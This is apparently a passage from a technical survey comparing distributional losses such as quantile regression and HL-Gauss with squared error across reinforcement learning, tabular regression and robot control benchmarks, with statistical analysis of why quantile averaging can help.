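Varying the number of quantiles shows what the distribution contributes. Results with 16 quantiles were broadly the same as with 128. With one quantile, the learner estimates only the median, and it did worse than ordinary TD in several of the noisy environments. But on the cycle with normally distributed rewards, the single median did better than 128 quantiles, which in turn beat ordinary TD. The median equals the mean there because the noise is symmetric. Since a single median does not represent the rest of the distribution, its advantage over TD there must come from its bounded steps. The other quantiles become useful when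 the returns are skewed and the median is a poor estimate of the mean.

### One step of randomness or the whole return

Rowland and colleagues also tested whether the quantiles have to describe the whole return. Their pseudo-quantile TD keeps the quantile update but builds each target from the average of the next state's quantiles:

r + γ · (average of the quantiles at x′).

The learner then estimates quantiles of this one-step target, so its estimates reflect only the randomness of the next step. On the trip across town, all five estimates at home would converge to −36, the single value a two-hot critic learns there.

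Like quantile TD, pseudo-quantile TD used high learning rates and did best in noisy environments. But it was generally somewhat less accurate than quantile TD, and in several noisy environments it was also less accurate than ordinary TD. Bounded steps were therefore not enough in those environments, and learning the full return distribution made a difference.

The cycle with bell-curve rewards helps explain why. Neither method is biased there, because the targets are symmetric, so the gap must come from noise in the updates. Quantile TD averages each step over 128 targets, whose upward and downward pushes partly cancel, whereas pseudo-quantile TD uses only one target per update. When quantile TD's estimates are correct in this environment, the share of its targets below the median is between 0.31 and 0.69 about two-thirds of the time, and the variance of the median's step is about an eighth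 of pseudo-quantile TD's. Rowland and colleagues found that the variance was often several times higher for pseudo-quantile TD.

Part of that difference is not a real disadvantage for pseudo-quantile TD. The one-step quantiles lie less than half as far apart as the quantiles of the return, so pseudo-quantile TD can make the same progress with a smaller learning rate, which reduces its variance.

Pseudo-quantile TD and two-hot are the scalar-target counterparts of quantile TD and C51, and each did worse than the method that learns from the full return distribution. HL-Gauss, however, beat C51 using only a smoothed scalar target. Farebrother and colleagues did not test a quantile agent on Atari, and Rowland and colleagues did not run HL-Gauss in the nine environments. Farebrother and colleagues write that their findings do not contradict the statistical argument for quantiles, because that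 argument does not depend on cross-entropy.

### How much noise it takes

Rowland and colleagues varied the noise in the rewards on the fixed cycle to find where the advantage begins. Ordinary TD was far better when the noise was small, but quantile TD improved steadily relative to it as the noise grew, and had overtaken it by the time the standard deviation reached 1. At that level the noise is as large as the differences between states, which is a lot of noise for a video game.

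They also tried rewards with infinite variance, drawn from a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom. This distribution has a mean, but in 1,000 updates about ten rewards lie more than 10 units from it and about one lies more than 30 units away. Quantile TD's bounded steps limit the effect of such rewards, and it was much more accurate on all three kinds of movement.

Farebrother and colleagues tested noise on Atari in two ways. In the first, they added a random number between 0 and η to every reward in the recorded games, with η set to 0.1, 0.3 or 1. As η increased, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error. But this noise is never negative, so it also raises the average reward by η/2. With γ = 0.99, that can raise the average return by as much as 50η, or 50 when η is 1. The test therefore makes the targets both noisier and larger, and squared error is sensitive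 to both changes.

The second test used the same 60 games without random action repeats. HL-Gauss and squared error then performed about equally well, and both beat C51. The plot's caption in the paper's first version says the opposite, that HL-Gauss is ahead only when the game is deterministic. The main text is probably right, since it matches the results with noisy rewards and the paper's conclusion. If the caption were right, the case that HL-Gauss helps by coping with noise would be much weaker.

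In 2017, C51 scored far higher than DQN on a deterministic emulator. But Farebrother and colleagues found that DQN trained with Adam outperformed C51 under deterministic dynamics, so a good deal of C51's original lead may have come from DQN's older optimiser.

### Targets that move during training

Targets in reinforcement learning are hard to learn because they are noisy and because they change during training. A network trained on one set of targets can become slow to learn the next, which researchers call a loss of plasticity.

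Farebrother and colleagues first studied this outside reinforcement learning, with small photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set. The network had to predict a number for each photograph, which the researchers computed as

sin(10⁵ · f(x)) + b,

where f is another network with random weights. They trained for 5,000 gradient steps with b = 0, then raised b to 8, 16, 24 and 32, with a new f each time. The targets contain no noise, and a larger b does not make the task harder in principle. Nevertheless, the network trained with squared error fitted the later targets more slowly. The two-hot and HL-Gauss networks reached roughly the same error at every stage, with HL-Gauss ahead.

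This is evidence that a classification loss can help without any noise. But the test favoured histograms, because the bins were set in advance from −40 to 40 and covered every target. An agent's designer cannot always choose such bins.

The second experiment was closer to the real problem. When an agent learns from recorded games in the usual way, its target depends on the action that currently has the highest estimated value at the next state, and that action can change whenever the estimates change. The researchers replaced it with the action recorded in the data, a method called SARSA, so that the agent only had to estimate the value of one fixed policy. With this change, most of HL-Gauss's advantage over squared error disappeared.

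They take this as evidence that HL-Gauss handles a changing policy better. Another possible reason is that SARSA also removes the overestimation that comes from picking the action with the highest estimate, which would reduce the advantage of a loss that is less sensitive to noise.

Either way, quantile TD must get some of its advantage from another source, because in the nine small environments the policy never changed and quantile TD still beat ordinary TD wherever there was randomness.

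To compare the features that the networks had learned, the researchers froze every layer of a trained network except the last, then trained a new linear output layer from scratch with reinforcement learning. Agents did better with features from cross-entropy training than with features from squared error, and best with features from HL-Gauss. This agrees with Lyle and colleagues' view that C51's benefit lies mainly in the earlier layers, but it suggests that the loss is the cause, because HL-Gauss produced better features than C51 without modelling the distribution of returns.

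### Larger networks

Bigger networks usually do better in supervised learning, but they often do worse in reinforcement learning with squared error. Farebrother and colleagues found that HL-Gauss removed much of this problem.

One test trained a single agent to play 63 variants of the game Asteroids for 15 billion frames. As the network grew from at most 2 million parameters to 44 million, scores fell significantly with squared error but rose slightly with HL-Gauss. HL-Gauss also scored higher at every network size on 29 variants of Space Invaders.

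In another test, one network learned to play 40 Atari games from recordings. Earlier researchers had used C51 for this and believed that the distributional loss was important for scaling. HL-Gauss improved on the best earlier result by about 45% with an 80-million-parameter network, so scaling does not require the return distribution either. The experiment took so much compute that each configuration had only one seed.

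Replacing squared error with HL-Gauss brought gains of about 30% on 20 Atari games (with a network that divides its work among several parallel copies of a layer), 40% on the word game Wordle and 67% on simulated robot grasping. The last two tests used transformers, the architecture behind language models, with 125 million and 60 million parameters. Only the loss changed, so these tests are good evidence that HL-Gauss helps in practice, but they do not show whether noise, moving targets or something else explains the gains.

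The chess experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of smoothing. A transformer learned to predict the chance of winning after each move from 15 billion examples labelled by the chess engine Stockfish. The labels were fixed and did not depend on the network's own estimates. A model trained with HL-Gauss solved more of 10,000 chess puzzles than one trained with targets that put all the probability on one of 128 bins. With 270 million parameters, the HL-Gauss model nearly matched AlphaZero running 400 search simulations. Smoothing therefore helps even when the targets are fixed. But the experiment did not include a squared-error model, because earlier work had already found that the single-bin targets did better than squared error.

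### Normalised scalar critics

The DQN network used as the baseline on the 60 Atari games dates from 2015. Many newer critics use layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer to a standard mean and spread. This can make training more stable without changing the loss, so a distributional critic might have a smaller advantage over a modern scalar critic.

*What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* tests this for robots that start with a policy learned from demonstrations. The policy stays frozen, and reinforcement learning adds a small correction to each action, often scaled down by a factor of ten. The critic's input is therefore almost the same whichever correction the agent chooses, which makes good corrections hard to distinguish from bad ones. Layer normalisation made the critic's estimates about twice as sensitive to the correction on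 a difficult peg-insertion task.

With normalisation in place, the researchers compared squared error with three distributional losses: C51's, quantile regression, and the truncated quantile loss, which discards the highest estimates. On two difficult tasks, squared error learned as fast as the others or faster. The comparison covers only early training because the agents eventually succeeded almost every time. The setting is also special because the agents began with a competent policy and so had less to learn than agents that begin with random actions.

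The researchers attribute the result to the corrections, which raised the average predicted value by 0.27 across 1,024 state-action pairs. They argue that squared error is enough because the signal is a shift in the mean. But they plotted predicted means from many situations, so the returns in any one situation could still have had two peaks. An agent that acts on the mean needs only to detect the shift, so the argument applies to most of the agents here, including C51.

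### Matched critics on robot tasks

*Generative Value Classifier* (Swerdlow, Dong and Finn, 2026) compared a larger set of critics on OGBench, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as moving cubes and solving button puzzles. The agents learned only from recorded attempts. In the squared-error agent, BFN, one network learns to imitate the recorded actions and proposes several candidates, and the critic picks the one with the highest value. The paper's own method, GVC, differs from BFN only in the critic.

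The table gives average success rates in percent over five tasks in each group, with eight seeds per task for most methods. IQN is a quantile critic that takes the quantile level as an input. Value Flows learns to turn random noise into samples of the return.

| Task group | C51 | IQN | Value Flows | BFN (squared error) | GVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene, sparse rewards | 6 | 86 | 94 | 86 | 98 |
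| Puzzle 3×3, sparse rewards | 2 | 19 | 21 | 97 | 98 |
| Puzzle 4×4 | 0 | 27 | 27 | 32 | 41 |
| Puzzle 4×5 | 0 | 18 | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| Puzzle 4×6 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Two cubes | 2 | 42 | 69 | 66 | 65 |
| Three cubes | 0 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 10 |

Averaged over the seven groups, BFN succeeded 44% of the time and Value Flows 35%. Without the 3×3 puzzle group, the averages are 35% for BFN and 37% for Value Flows. BFN's squared-error critic is therefore competitive with the best of the earlier distributional critics on these tasks, and much better than C51.

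C51's scores are so low that we can learn little from them about distributions in general. An agent that only imitated the recordings scored between 0% and 5% on these groups, so C51's critic seems to have barely improved the policy. Only BFN and GVC are closely matched. Swerdlow and colleagues copied the results of the other distributional methods from an earlier paper for three of the seven groups, so differences in the rest of the training could explain some of the gaps.

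GVC does learn a distribution, but it gets there by an unusual route. One part of its critic predicts the distribution of returns from the state alone. Another estimates how likely the chosen action would be given each possible return. Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(return | state, action) ∝ p(action | state, return) · p(return | state).

Suppose a traveller at home takes the bridge route half the time and the ring road otherwise. The return is −20 with probability 0.3, −36 with probability 0.5 and −60 with probability 0.2. Only the bridge route gives −20 or −60, and only the ring road gives −36. For the bridge route, the rule leaves weights of 0.3 on −20 and 0.2 on −60, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4 and give the correct mean of −36.

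The critic measures the likelihood of an action only approximately, so its distribution can have the wrong mean. The critic therefore also has a squared-error loss that pulls this mean towards the ordinary TD target. Without this loss, GVC succeeded less than 10% of the time on each of the three tasks tested.

GVC's advantage over BFN does not come only from knowing the return distribution. On a difficult task in which a robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it, GVC succeeded about 85% of the time, but only about 50% without the loss that trains its action model. Training the action model on all returns equally, so that it learned about actions but not about which returns they lead to, raised success to about 70% and recovered more than half of the difference. Much of the gain therefore came from giving the critic more to predict, in this case about actions, which is an explanation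 Bellemare and colleagues had suggested in 2017 for the benefits of distributional prediction.

The results were similar when the agents went on to practise after learning from the recordings. Across six tasks, average success reached 99% for GVC, 89% for BFN, 80% for Value Flows and 28% for IQN. BFN was less reliable than its average suggests, since two of its eight seeds collapsed on one of the puzzles. Each GVC training update took 15.6 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 to 3.4 for several scalar critics.

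### Two comparisons in simulated movement

*Dual-Flow Reinforcement Learning with State-Aware Exploration* (Li, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) suggests that predicting the distribution itself helps. It compares a critic that generates samples of the return and averages them to get a value with one that predicts only the expected return, keeping the policy network the same. On two tasks, a trotting dog and a running humanoid, the distributional critic learned faster and reached higher scores.

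Some of the gain may come from better exploration as well as better value estimates. The agent in Li and colleagues' system adjusts its exploration partly by checking whether its most likely actions are also those with the most uncertain returns. This requires the spread of the predicted returns, which a critic that outputs one number cannot provide. The dog task also leaves little room for improvement, since SAC, a standard algorithm with a scalar critic, scored 916 out of 1,000 and the full system scored 938. On the humanoid task, the full system scored 433 and SAC scored 204, but the two systems differ in far more than the critic.

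Chang and colleagues also ran a squared-error critic on their 11 simulated movement tasks, with the same TD3 algorithm, ten seeds and 3 million steps. Their HL-Gauss critics had 128 bins, over either a fixed range from −100 to 100 or a learned range. On humanoid tasks, the learned-range critic outperformed both the fixed-range critic and the squared-error critic. But on two tasks, turning an object with a finger and balancing on one leg, neither HL-Gauss critic clearly beat squared error.

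The researchers blame the cross-entropy loss for these two results, since the critic with the fixed range also did poorly. But another of their experiments suggests that the range was at least part of the problem. The HL-Gauss critic's scores on the finger task improved when they gave it, from the start, the range that the learning critic had reached by the end of training.

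## Tests in ordinary regression: does a distributional loss improve the point prediction

In ordinary regression, the targets stay fixed during training and no policy depends on the predictions. If a distributional loss still gives better single-number predictions there, the moving targets of reinforcement learning cannot be the reason. Long before neural networks, statisticians studied the simpler question of which summary of a list of noisy measurements tends to lie closest to the true centre.

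### Means, medians and averages of quantiles

Suppose n measurements scatter symmetrically around an unknown centre with standard deviation σ. The mean of the list has variance σ²/n. For large n, the sample quantile at level τ has variance

τ(1 − τ) / (n f²),

where f is the density of the measurements at that quantile. For a bell curve the density at the median is 0.399/σ, so the median has variance 0.25/0.159 = 1.57 times σ²/n. The median's efficiency relative to the mean is therefore 1/1.57, or about 0.64. A median of 100 measurements is about as accurate as a mean of 64.

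Averaging a few quantiles recovers most of the efficiency lost by using the median alone. For data from a bell curve, each sample quartile has variance 1.86 σ²/n, which is higher than the median's. But the errors of the two quartiles have a correlation of only one-third, so their average has variance 1.86 × (1 + 1/3)/2 = 1.24 σ²/n and an efficiency of 0.81. The average of the quantiles at levels 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 has an efficiency of 0.88. *On Some Useful “Inefficient” Statistics* (Mosteller, 1992; first published in 1946) proposed estimates of this kind for large data sets on punched cards, where sorting was easier than arithmetic. Gastwirth's 1966 version gives weight 0.3 to each of the quantiles at one-third and two-thirds and 0.4 to the median.

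The table gives each estimator's efficiency relative to the mean for normally distributed errors and for two distributions with heavier tails. An estimator beats the mean when its value is above 1.

| Estimator | Bell curve | Double exponential | t-distribution, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 0.64 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| Gastwirth's average | 0.80 | 1.69 | 1.90 |
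| Average of the nine deciles | 0.96 | 1.20 | 1.69 |

The mean is the best estimator when the errors are normally distributed, but the worst when they have heavy tails. The average of the deciles is a good compromise, since it is 4% worse than the mean when the errors are normal and much better when they aren't.

Averaging more quantiles makes the estimate approach the mean, because the average of all n sorted measurements is their mean. The advantage with heavy tails therefore disappears as the number of quantiles grows. The deciles did well because they leave out the most extreme tenth of the measurements on each side. A model that fitted 999 quantiles separately for each input and then averaged them would gain almost nothing in efficiency over the mean. Any gain has to come from sharing information between levels or between inputs.

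### Composite quantile regression

Zou and Yuan (2008), in *Composite quantile regression and the oracle Model Selection Theory*, share the slopes. They assume a linear model in which the errors have the same distribution for every input. The quantile lines are then parallel and differ only in height, so one set of slopes β can serve all K levels. The method minimises

Σₖ Σᵢ ρ_{τₖ}(yᵢ − bₖ − xᵢᵀβ)

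over β and K separate intercepts bₖ.

With many evenly spaced levels, the push that an observation gives to the slopes depends only on its rank among the errors. An error larger than 80% of the others pushes by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, whatever its size. Ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, a distribution with variance 1/12, and this is where the 12 in the efficiency formula comes from. Relative to least squares, the efficiency of the slopes is

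12 σ² (∫ f(ε)² dε)²,

where f is the density of the errors. For a bell curve the integral is 0.282/σ, which gives 0.955. The efficiency is 1.5 for double exponential errors and 1.9 for the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Zou and Yuan found that nine levels already come very close to these limits, and they suggest 19, from 0.05 to 0.95.

They also prove that the efficiency is above 0.70 for any error distribution with finite variance that meets their conditions, so the method can never lose much efficiency. The bound is loose, because Hodges and Lehmann proved in 1956 that the minimum is 0.864 for a rank-based test whose efficiency has the same formula.

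The advantage of composite quantile regression over least squares has no upper limit. Suppose 90% of the errors come from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and 10% from one with standard deviation 0.001. By the formula, least squares would need about 105 times as much data to match composite quantile regression. Given a large enough sample, the rank-based pushes fit the line closely to the tenth of the observations that lie almost exactly on it, while least squares gives those observations no more weight than the rest.

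If the variance is infinite, least squares no longer improves at its usual rate as data is added, but composite quantile regression still does. *Composite Lp-quantile regression, near quantile regression and the oracle model selection theory* (2025) replaces the pinball loss with one that raises errors to a power p above 1. It proves that for some values of p this does better than Zou and Yuan's composite quantile regression, even when the variance is infinite.

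These results depend on the quantile lines being parallel. The lines for Engel's households fan out, so a single shared slope would be a compromise between them and might not match the slope of the mean. The efficiency gain also applies only to the slopes. Predicting a mean still requires averaging the intercepts, so the limits of averaging quantiles still apply.

A neural network with many quantile outputs shares its earlier layers across quantile levels, much as Zou and Yuan's method shares β, but the network's quantiles need not be parallel. The theorem therefore makes a gain plausible for networks but does not give its size.

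### Extra information or easier optimisation

In 2024, Imani and colleagues tried to explain why Imani and White's classification loss had improved the predicted mean. The network might benefit because a distribution contains more information to learn from, or because cross-entropy is easier to minimise.

In their first experiment, Imani and colleagues trained a network to fit 500 noiseless points on the curve sin(αx) + β. Each input has only one possible target, so its distribution carries no extra information. They tried a wide range of learning rates for each loss and kept the best. HL-Gauss, which spreads each target over neighbouring bins with a bell curve, fitted the rapidly oscillating curves much faster than squared error did. Raising the offset β from 0 to 10 slowed training with squared error but did not affect HL-Gauss.

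The result with the offset is less impressive than it looks because the bins were set in advance to cover the range from −1.5 to 11.5, whereas the squared-error network had to learn the offset. Subtracting the average from the targets, as most practitioners do, would remove that disadvantage. The result with rapid oscillation has no similarly easy fix.

They then used four real data sets: the position of a CT image along the body, the release year of a song, hourly bike rentals and a telecommunications problem. Every method used the same network except for its output layer. The table shows errors for the CT images, averaged over five random splits of the data. MAE is the mean absolute error and RMSE is the root-mean-square error.

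| Training loss | Training MAE | Test MAE | Test RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.140 | 0.176 | 0.267 |
| Squared error, clipped gradients | 0.111 | 0.148 | 0.231 |
| Absolute error | 0.121 | 0.162 | 0.389 |
| Mixture of bell curves | 0.114 | 0.153 | 0.308 |
| Softmax output, squared error (better of two versions) | 0.065 | 0.105 | 0.301 |
| Cross-entropy, all probability on one bin | 0.309 | 0.335 | 0.660 |
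| HL-Gauss | 0.061 | 0.098 | 0.274 |

The mixture of bell curves also learns a full distribution, and it did no better than squared error with clipped gradients. Predicting a distribution was therefore not enough. Sensitivity to outliers is not the explanation either, because absolute error is robust to them and still did worse than HL-Gauss on three of the four data sets. A softmax output with squared error almost matched HL-Gauss on the CT images but was consistently worse on the other three, so the softmax seems to account for part of the gain. (On Atari it had accounted for none.)

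The training errors support the optimisation view. HL-Gauss cut the test MAE by 0.078 relative to squared error, and the training MAE by 0.079. The gap between training and test error is about the same for both losses, so the lower test error came from fitting the training data more closely.

Imani and colleagues also tested whether predicting a distribution helps the network learn better features. They compared the features of networks trained on the distribution with those of networks trained on the mean. They also added the distribution, or its higher moments, as a side task for a network that predicts the mean. They conclude that the gains come from better optimisation, not from modelling extra information.

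The shape of the target strongly affects the error. Putting all the probability on one bin gave nearly twice the test error of training with squared error, and Imani and colleagues attribute most of the difference between this loss and HL-Gauss to rounding. Spreading a little probability evenly over all the bins, as label smoothing does in ordinary classification, increased the error on every data set because it pulls the target's mean towards the centre of the range. For example, if the bins run from 0 to 100 and the outcome is 90, spreading a tenth of the probability evenly lowers the target's mean to 86.

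By contrast, *Neural Regression For Scale-Varying Targets* (2022) reports that one-bin targets corrected some limitations of squared error on tabular, image and text data. Its algorithm makes very fine bins practical, which would reduce the rounding that hurt the one-bin loss on the CT images, so the two results may not conflict.

### The error measure can decide the verdict

On the CT images, HL-Gauss had the lowest test MAE, slightly below that of the softmax output with squared error. But its RMSE was no better than that of plain squared error and worse than that of squared error with clipped gradients. It also varied a lot between runs (standard error 0.090), so the RMSE ranking is uncertain. Imani and colleagues judged the methods mainly by MAE, partly because it varied less.

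When errors are normally distributed, the RMSE is about 1.25 times the MAE. For HL-Gauss it was 2.8 times, which suggests many small errors and a few large ones. For example, an error of 0.07 on 99% of the images and 2.7 on the other 1% would give roughly the same RMSE and MAE. Whether this is better than having steadier errors depends on how much harm a large error does.

Predicting the mean minimises RMSE, while predicting the median minimises MAE, so a method can win on MAE by moving its predictions towards the median. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 minutes. The table compares three predictions made with perfect knowledge of that distribution.

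| Prediction | Minutes | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 73.6 | 100.0 |
| Average of the nine deciles | 88 | 71.0 | 100.7 |
| Median | 69 | 69.3 | 104.6 |

The average of the deciles has a lower MAE but a higher RMSE than the mean because it leaves out the longest waits. Neither result measures how well a model has learned. With several hundred quantiles, the average would almost equal the mean, and the two would have nearly the same errors.

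The same conflict can arise even when the error is the distance from the true mean. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* studies outcomes between 0 and 1 whose average is close to 1. With n observations, training with log-loss (cross-entropy with two classes) can make the mean absolute distance shrink in proportion to 1/n, which squared error does not always achieve. But the root-mean-square distance under log-loss can still shrink only as fast as 1/√n. The proofs use a rare input that makes up 1/n of the data. If n is 10,000 and a model is wrong by 0.5 on that input and right everywhere else, the mean absolute distance is 0.00005 and the root-mean-square distance is 0.005, a hundred times larger.

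Tabular benchmarks avoid some of this ambiguity by mostly using one kind of measure. According to Landsgesell and colleagues, regression models on TabArena and TALENT, two widely used collections, are scored mainly by RMSE and R², which are both based on squared error. To do best there, a model trained with a distributional loss has to achieve lower squared error than models trained to minimize it.

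### Eighteen losses on 41 tables

In the broadest test of that kind, *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression*, Rudenko, Bulgakov and colleagues (October 2026) compared 18 training objectives on 41 tables from the BeyondArena benchmark. For each table and loss, they searched up to 100 settings of the network, loss and optimiser for at most 24 hours and kept the setting with the lowest validation RMSE. They then trained that setting from scratch with 15 random seeds and measured its test RMSE. A loss counts as winning on a table only if its average RMSE plus one standard deviation is below the average RMSE from training with squared error.

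This is a demanding baseline, and most of the alternatives did not consistently beat it on a plain feed-forward network. The three that did were the quantile loss, HL-Gauss and a close relative of HL-Gauss. The quantile network predicted between 32 and 1,024 quantiles and averaged them to get its point prediction. Rudenko and colleagues then tried the quantile loss and HL-Gauss on three stronger networks designed for tables. The gains are median reductions in RMSE relative to squared error on the same network. The results on the rest of the 41 tables were ties.

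| Network | Quantile gain | Tables won and lost with quantiles | HL-Gauss gain | Tables won and lost with HL-Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabM | 0.58% | 20 won, 5 lost | 0.54% | 17 won, 5 lost |
| RealMLP | 0.40% | 20 won, 5 lost | 0.12% | 13 won, 11 lost |
| TabPack | 0.46% | 18 won, 2 lost | 0.06% | 8 won, 13 lost |
| Plain network | 0.55% | 21 won, 5 lost | 0.65% | 19 won, 5 lost |

The quantile loss helps on all four networks, while HL-Gauss helps clearly on only two. Qu and colleagues' early experiments for TabICLv2 also favoured quantiles, although TabPFN-3 does very well with a histogram. The typical gain is about half a percent, and squared error was ahead on some tables, such as one of food delivery times. But the quantile loss cut the error by about 7.5% on Californian house prices, and HL-Gauss did about as well on prices of used Fiat 500s.

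The optimiser made a larger difference than the loss. For the plain network trained with squared error, switching from AdamW, a common default, to the newer Muon reduced RMSE by a median of 1.50%. Keeping AdamW and changing the loss reduced it by 0.78% with HL-Gauss and 0.67% with quantiles. If a comparison changed both the loss and the optimiser, as QR-DQN's comparison with DQN did, gains from the optimiser would be attributed to the loss.

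Absolute error and the Huber loss have bounded gradients, and a softmax output trained on squared error has the same form as HL-Gauss's output, but neither property was enough for a consistent gain. Predicting the mean and variance of a bell curve gave a median gain of 0.25%, with 10 wins and 8 losses. The test is weaker evidence about gradients than it could be, because Rudenko and colleagues clipped the gradients for every loss, which protects squared error from its largest steps.

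The results also depend on a single split of each table into training, validation and test data. The 15 seeds show how much the results vary with the random starting weights, but not whether a different split would change the winner. This matters less for the overall pattern across the 41 tables than for any one table.

### One stopping point for every input

Networks usually overfit if they train for too long, so practitioners stop when the validation error stops improving. Rudenko and colleagues found that the best time to stop differs between parts of the same data set. They built an artificial tabular data set in which the noise in the training outcomes varied with the input, while the validation and test outcomes had no noise. The quantile network started to fit the noise in the noisiest regions before it had finished learning the cleaner ones. When they repeated the experiment with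 the same amount of noise everywhere, the best time to stop no longer differed between regions.

To measure how much accuracy is lost on real data by using one stopping point for all inputs, they divided the validation and test data into five groups by estimated noise and chose a separate stopping point for each group. On the seven largest tables, the median RMSE fell by 0.18%. Five random groups of the same size gave no improvement, so the gain comes from grouping by noise. Some tables improved more than the median. The error fell from 1,354 to 1,287, or about 5%, on store sales and by 2.4% on San Francisco permit times.

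A loss that slows overfitting in noisy regions will look better when training stops at the same time for all regions, even if it would learn no better mean with a separate stopping time for each. The effect of stopping time is comparable in size to the quantile loss's half-percent lead over squared error. Rudenko and colleagues ran the grouping test only on the quantile loss and a variant of it, so it is unclear how much of that lead comes from the shared stopping time.

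Their variant, AdaQR, tries to reduce the conflict during training by replacing each observed outcome with a bell curve around it. The network learns how wide the curve should be for each input. Inputs with noisy outcomes get wide curves, which makes their quantiles less sensitive to any single observation. On the 28 tables with at least 1,000 training rows, AdaQR raised the median gain over squared error from 0.39% to 0.97% on TabM, but only from 0.22% to 0.25% on TabPack. On RealMLP, where the method needed an extra term to keep the widths accurate, the gain rose from 0.35% to 0.82%. Giving every input the same width, even a carefully tuned one, lowered RealMLP's gain to 0.14%, less than the quantile loss achieved without smoothing.

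## Tests with several distinct good answers: separate quantiles against joint samples

In the regression tables, each row had one number to predict. A robot's next movement or a weather map consists of many numbers that have to fit together. A network that predicts quantiles for each number separately learns each number's marginal distribution, but not the joint distribution, which also describes which values occur together.

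### Two ways past an obstacle

Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle at (0, 0), and half of its demonstrations go through (−1, 1) and half through (1, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), so a policy trained on squared error drives into the obstacle. Absolute error does not reliably help, because each coordinate is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Its distribution function is 0.5 between those values, so every value from −1 to 1 is a median.

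A good quantile model correctly predicts −1 for each coordinate at levels below 0.5 and 1 at levels above. But to turn quantiles into a movement, the designer has to choose a level for each coordinate. If the levels are random and independent, the robot goes through (−1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, though nobody demonstrated the last two. Using the same level for both coordinates is worse, because the robot then always goes through (−1, −1) or (1, 1). Opposite levels would work, but the designer can't learn that from the two sets of quantiles.

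The pinball loss cannot detect the mistake because it scores each coordinate separately. The energy score, which Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) use in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, compares whole points:

E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, y is the outcome and ‖·‖ is the distance between two points. With a single coordinate it equals the CRPS. Lower is better for both scores in the table.

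| Forecast | Movements it produces | Sum of the two CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0, 0) | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Quantiles, same level | (−1, −1), (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| Quantiles, independent levels | all four corners | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| True joint distribution | (−1, 1), (1, −1) | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The problem grows quickly with the number of coordinates. If a movement had 60 coordinates with two possible values each, sampling a quantile level independently for each coordinate would reproduce one of two demonstrations about once in 6 × 10¹⁷ tries.

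### A quantile head for robots

In *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) put quantile outputs on π0.5, a robot model from Physical Intelligence.

1. A pretrained vision-language network, whose weights stay frozen, encodes the camera images, the written instruction and the robot's state.
2. A smaller network, the action expert, reads this encoding with the help of 16 trainable vectors called prompts.
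3. For each of the next ten time steps, the expert predicts six motion commands and one gripper command. For each command it outputs a median and ten positive gaps on either side. Adding up the gaps gives 21 quantiles, at levels from 0.025 to 0.975, that cannot cross.
4. Training averages the pinball loss over the 21 levels. It ignores a random tenth of the commands in each example, to reduce overfitting.
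5. The robot executes the ten medians, then takes new images and repeats the process.

The network makes the whole prediction in one pass. The gaps start from the median rather than the lowest quantile, so an error in a gap doesn't change the median.

The main test was LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten manipulation tasks, such as putting objects in a basket. The "Long" group contains the longer, harder tasks. The table compares action heads on the same starting model.

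| Training | Average success | Success on Long | Mean episode time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 96.0% | 93.0% | 8.73 s |
| Absolute error | 97.3% | 95.0% | 8.13 s |
| Flow matching | 96.3% | 94.0% | 12.57 s |
| Quantile head, loss on the median only | 97.5% | 96.0% | – |
| Quantile head, all 21 levels | 99.3% | 98.6% | 5.88 s |

Flow matching, which generates an action from random noise in several steps, is the usual head for π0.5. The quantile head beat it by three percentage points, even though the robot executed only the medians. Training the same head on the median alone gave 97.5%, about the same as training with absolute error, which has the same minimiser. Training on the other 20 quantiles therefore improved the policy.

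With 100 episodes for each of the 40 tasks, the quantile head failed about 30 times in 4,000 episodes and the absolute-error head about 110 times. This difference is too large to be explained by chance variation between episodes. The first three heads in the table have whole-number percentages in every task group, which would be very unlikely with 1,000 episodes per group. Wang and colleagues may have rounded these scores or run fewer episodes.

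The gain also depends on the number of quantiles. Wang and colleagues tried seven different numbers on the Long group, and their default of 21 did best. With 5 to 11 quantiles, the success rate was between 95.7% and 96.5%, about the same as with the median alone.

The quantile head also did better on two real-robot tasks. It placed an apple on a plate in 52% of trials, against 31% for an ordinary π0.5, and removed a block from a plate in 98% of trials, against 86%. But the ordinary model's vision-language network was also retrained, while the quantile version kept that network frozen and added prompts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the quantiles.

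### Why extra quantiles might steady the median

Wang and colleagues use variance to explain the gain. When a model is trained on the median alone, every demonstration pushes its estimate up or down by ½, even if the estimate is already correct, in which case the variance of the push is ¼.

Now suppose the model has quantiles at levels 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and that the gaps between them are already correct and stay fixed, so that all three move together. The push is the average of three pinball pushes. If the demonstrated value lies outside the range of the three quantiles, which happens 80% of the time, the push is still ½. If it lies inside, the pushes partly cancel and leave only 1/6. The variance is

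0.8 × ¼ + 0.2 × 1/36 = 0.206,

which is 18% lower than before.

Smaller pushes help only if they don't slow error correction too much. The speed of correction depends on how many demonstrations lie close to the quantiles. For a bell curve, the average density at the three quantiles is 2% lower than at the median, so the learner needs slightly larger steps to keep up. These raise the variance by about 4%, leaving a net reduction of about 14%. Wang and colleagues prove that some reduction always remains if the quantile levels are close enough to 0.5, because the variance falls in proportion to their distance from 0.5, while the speed changes only with the square of that distance.

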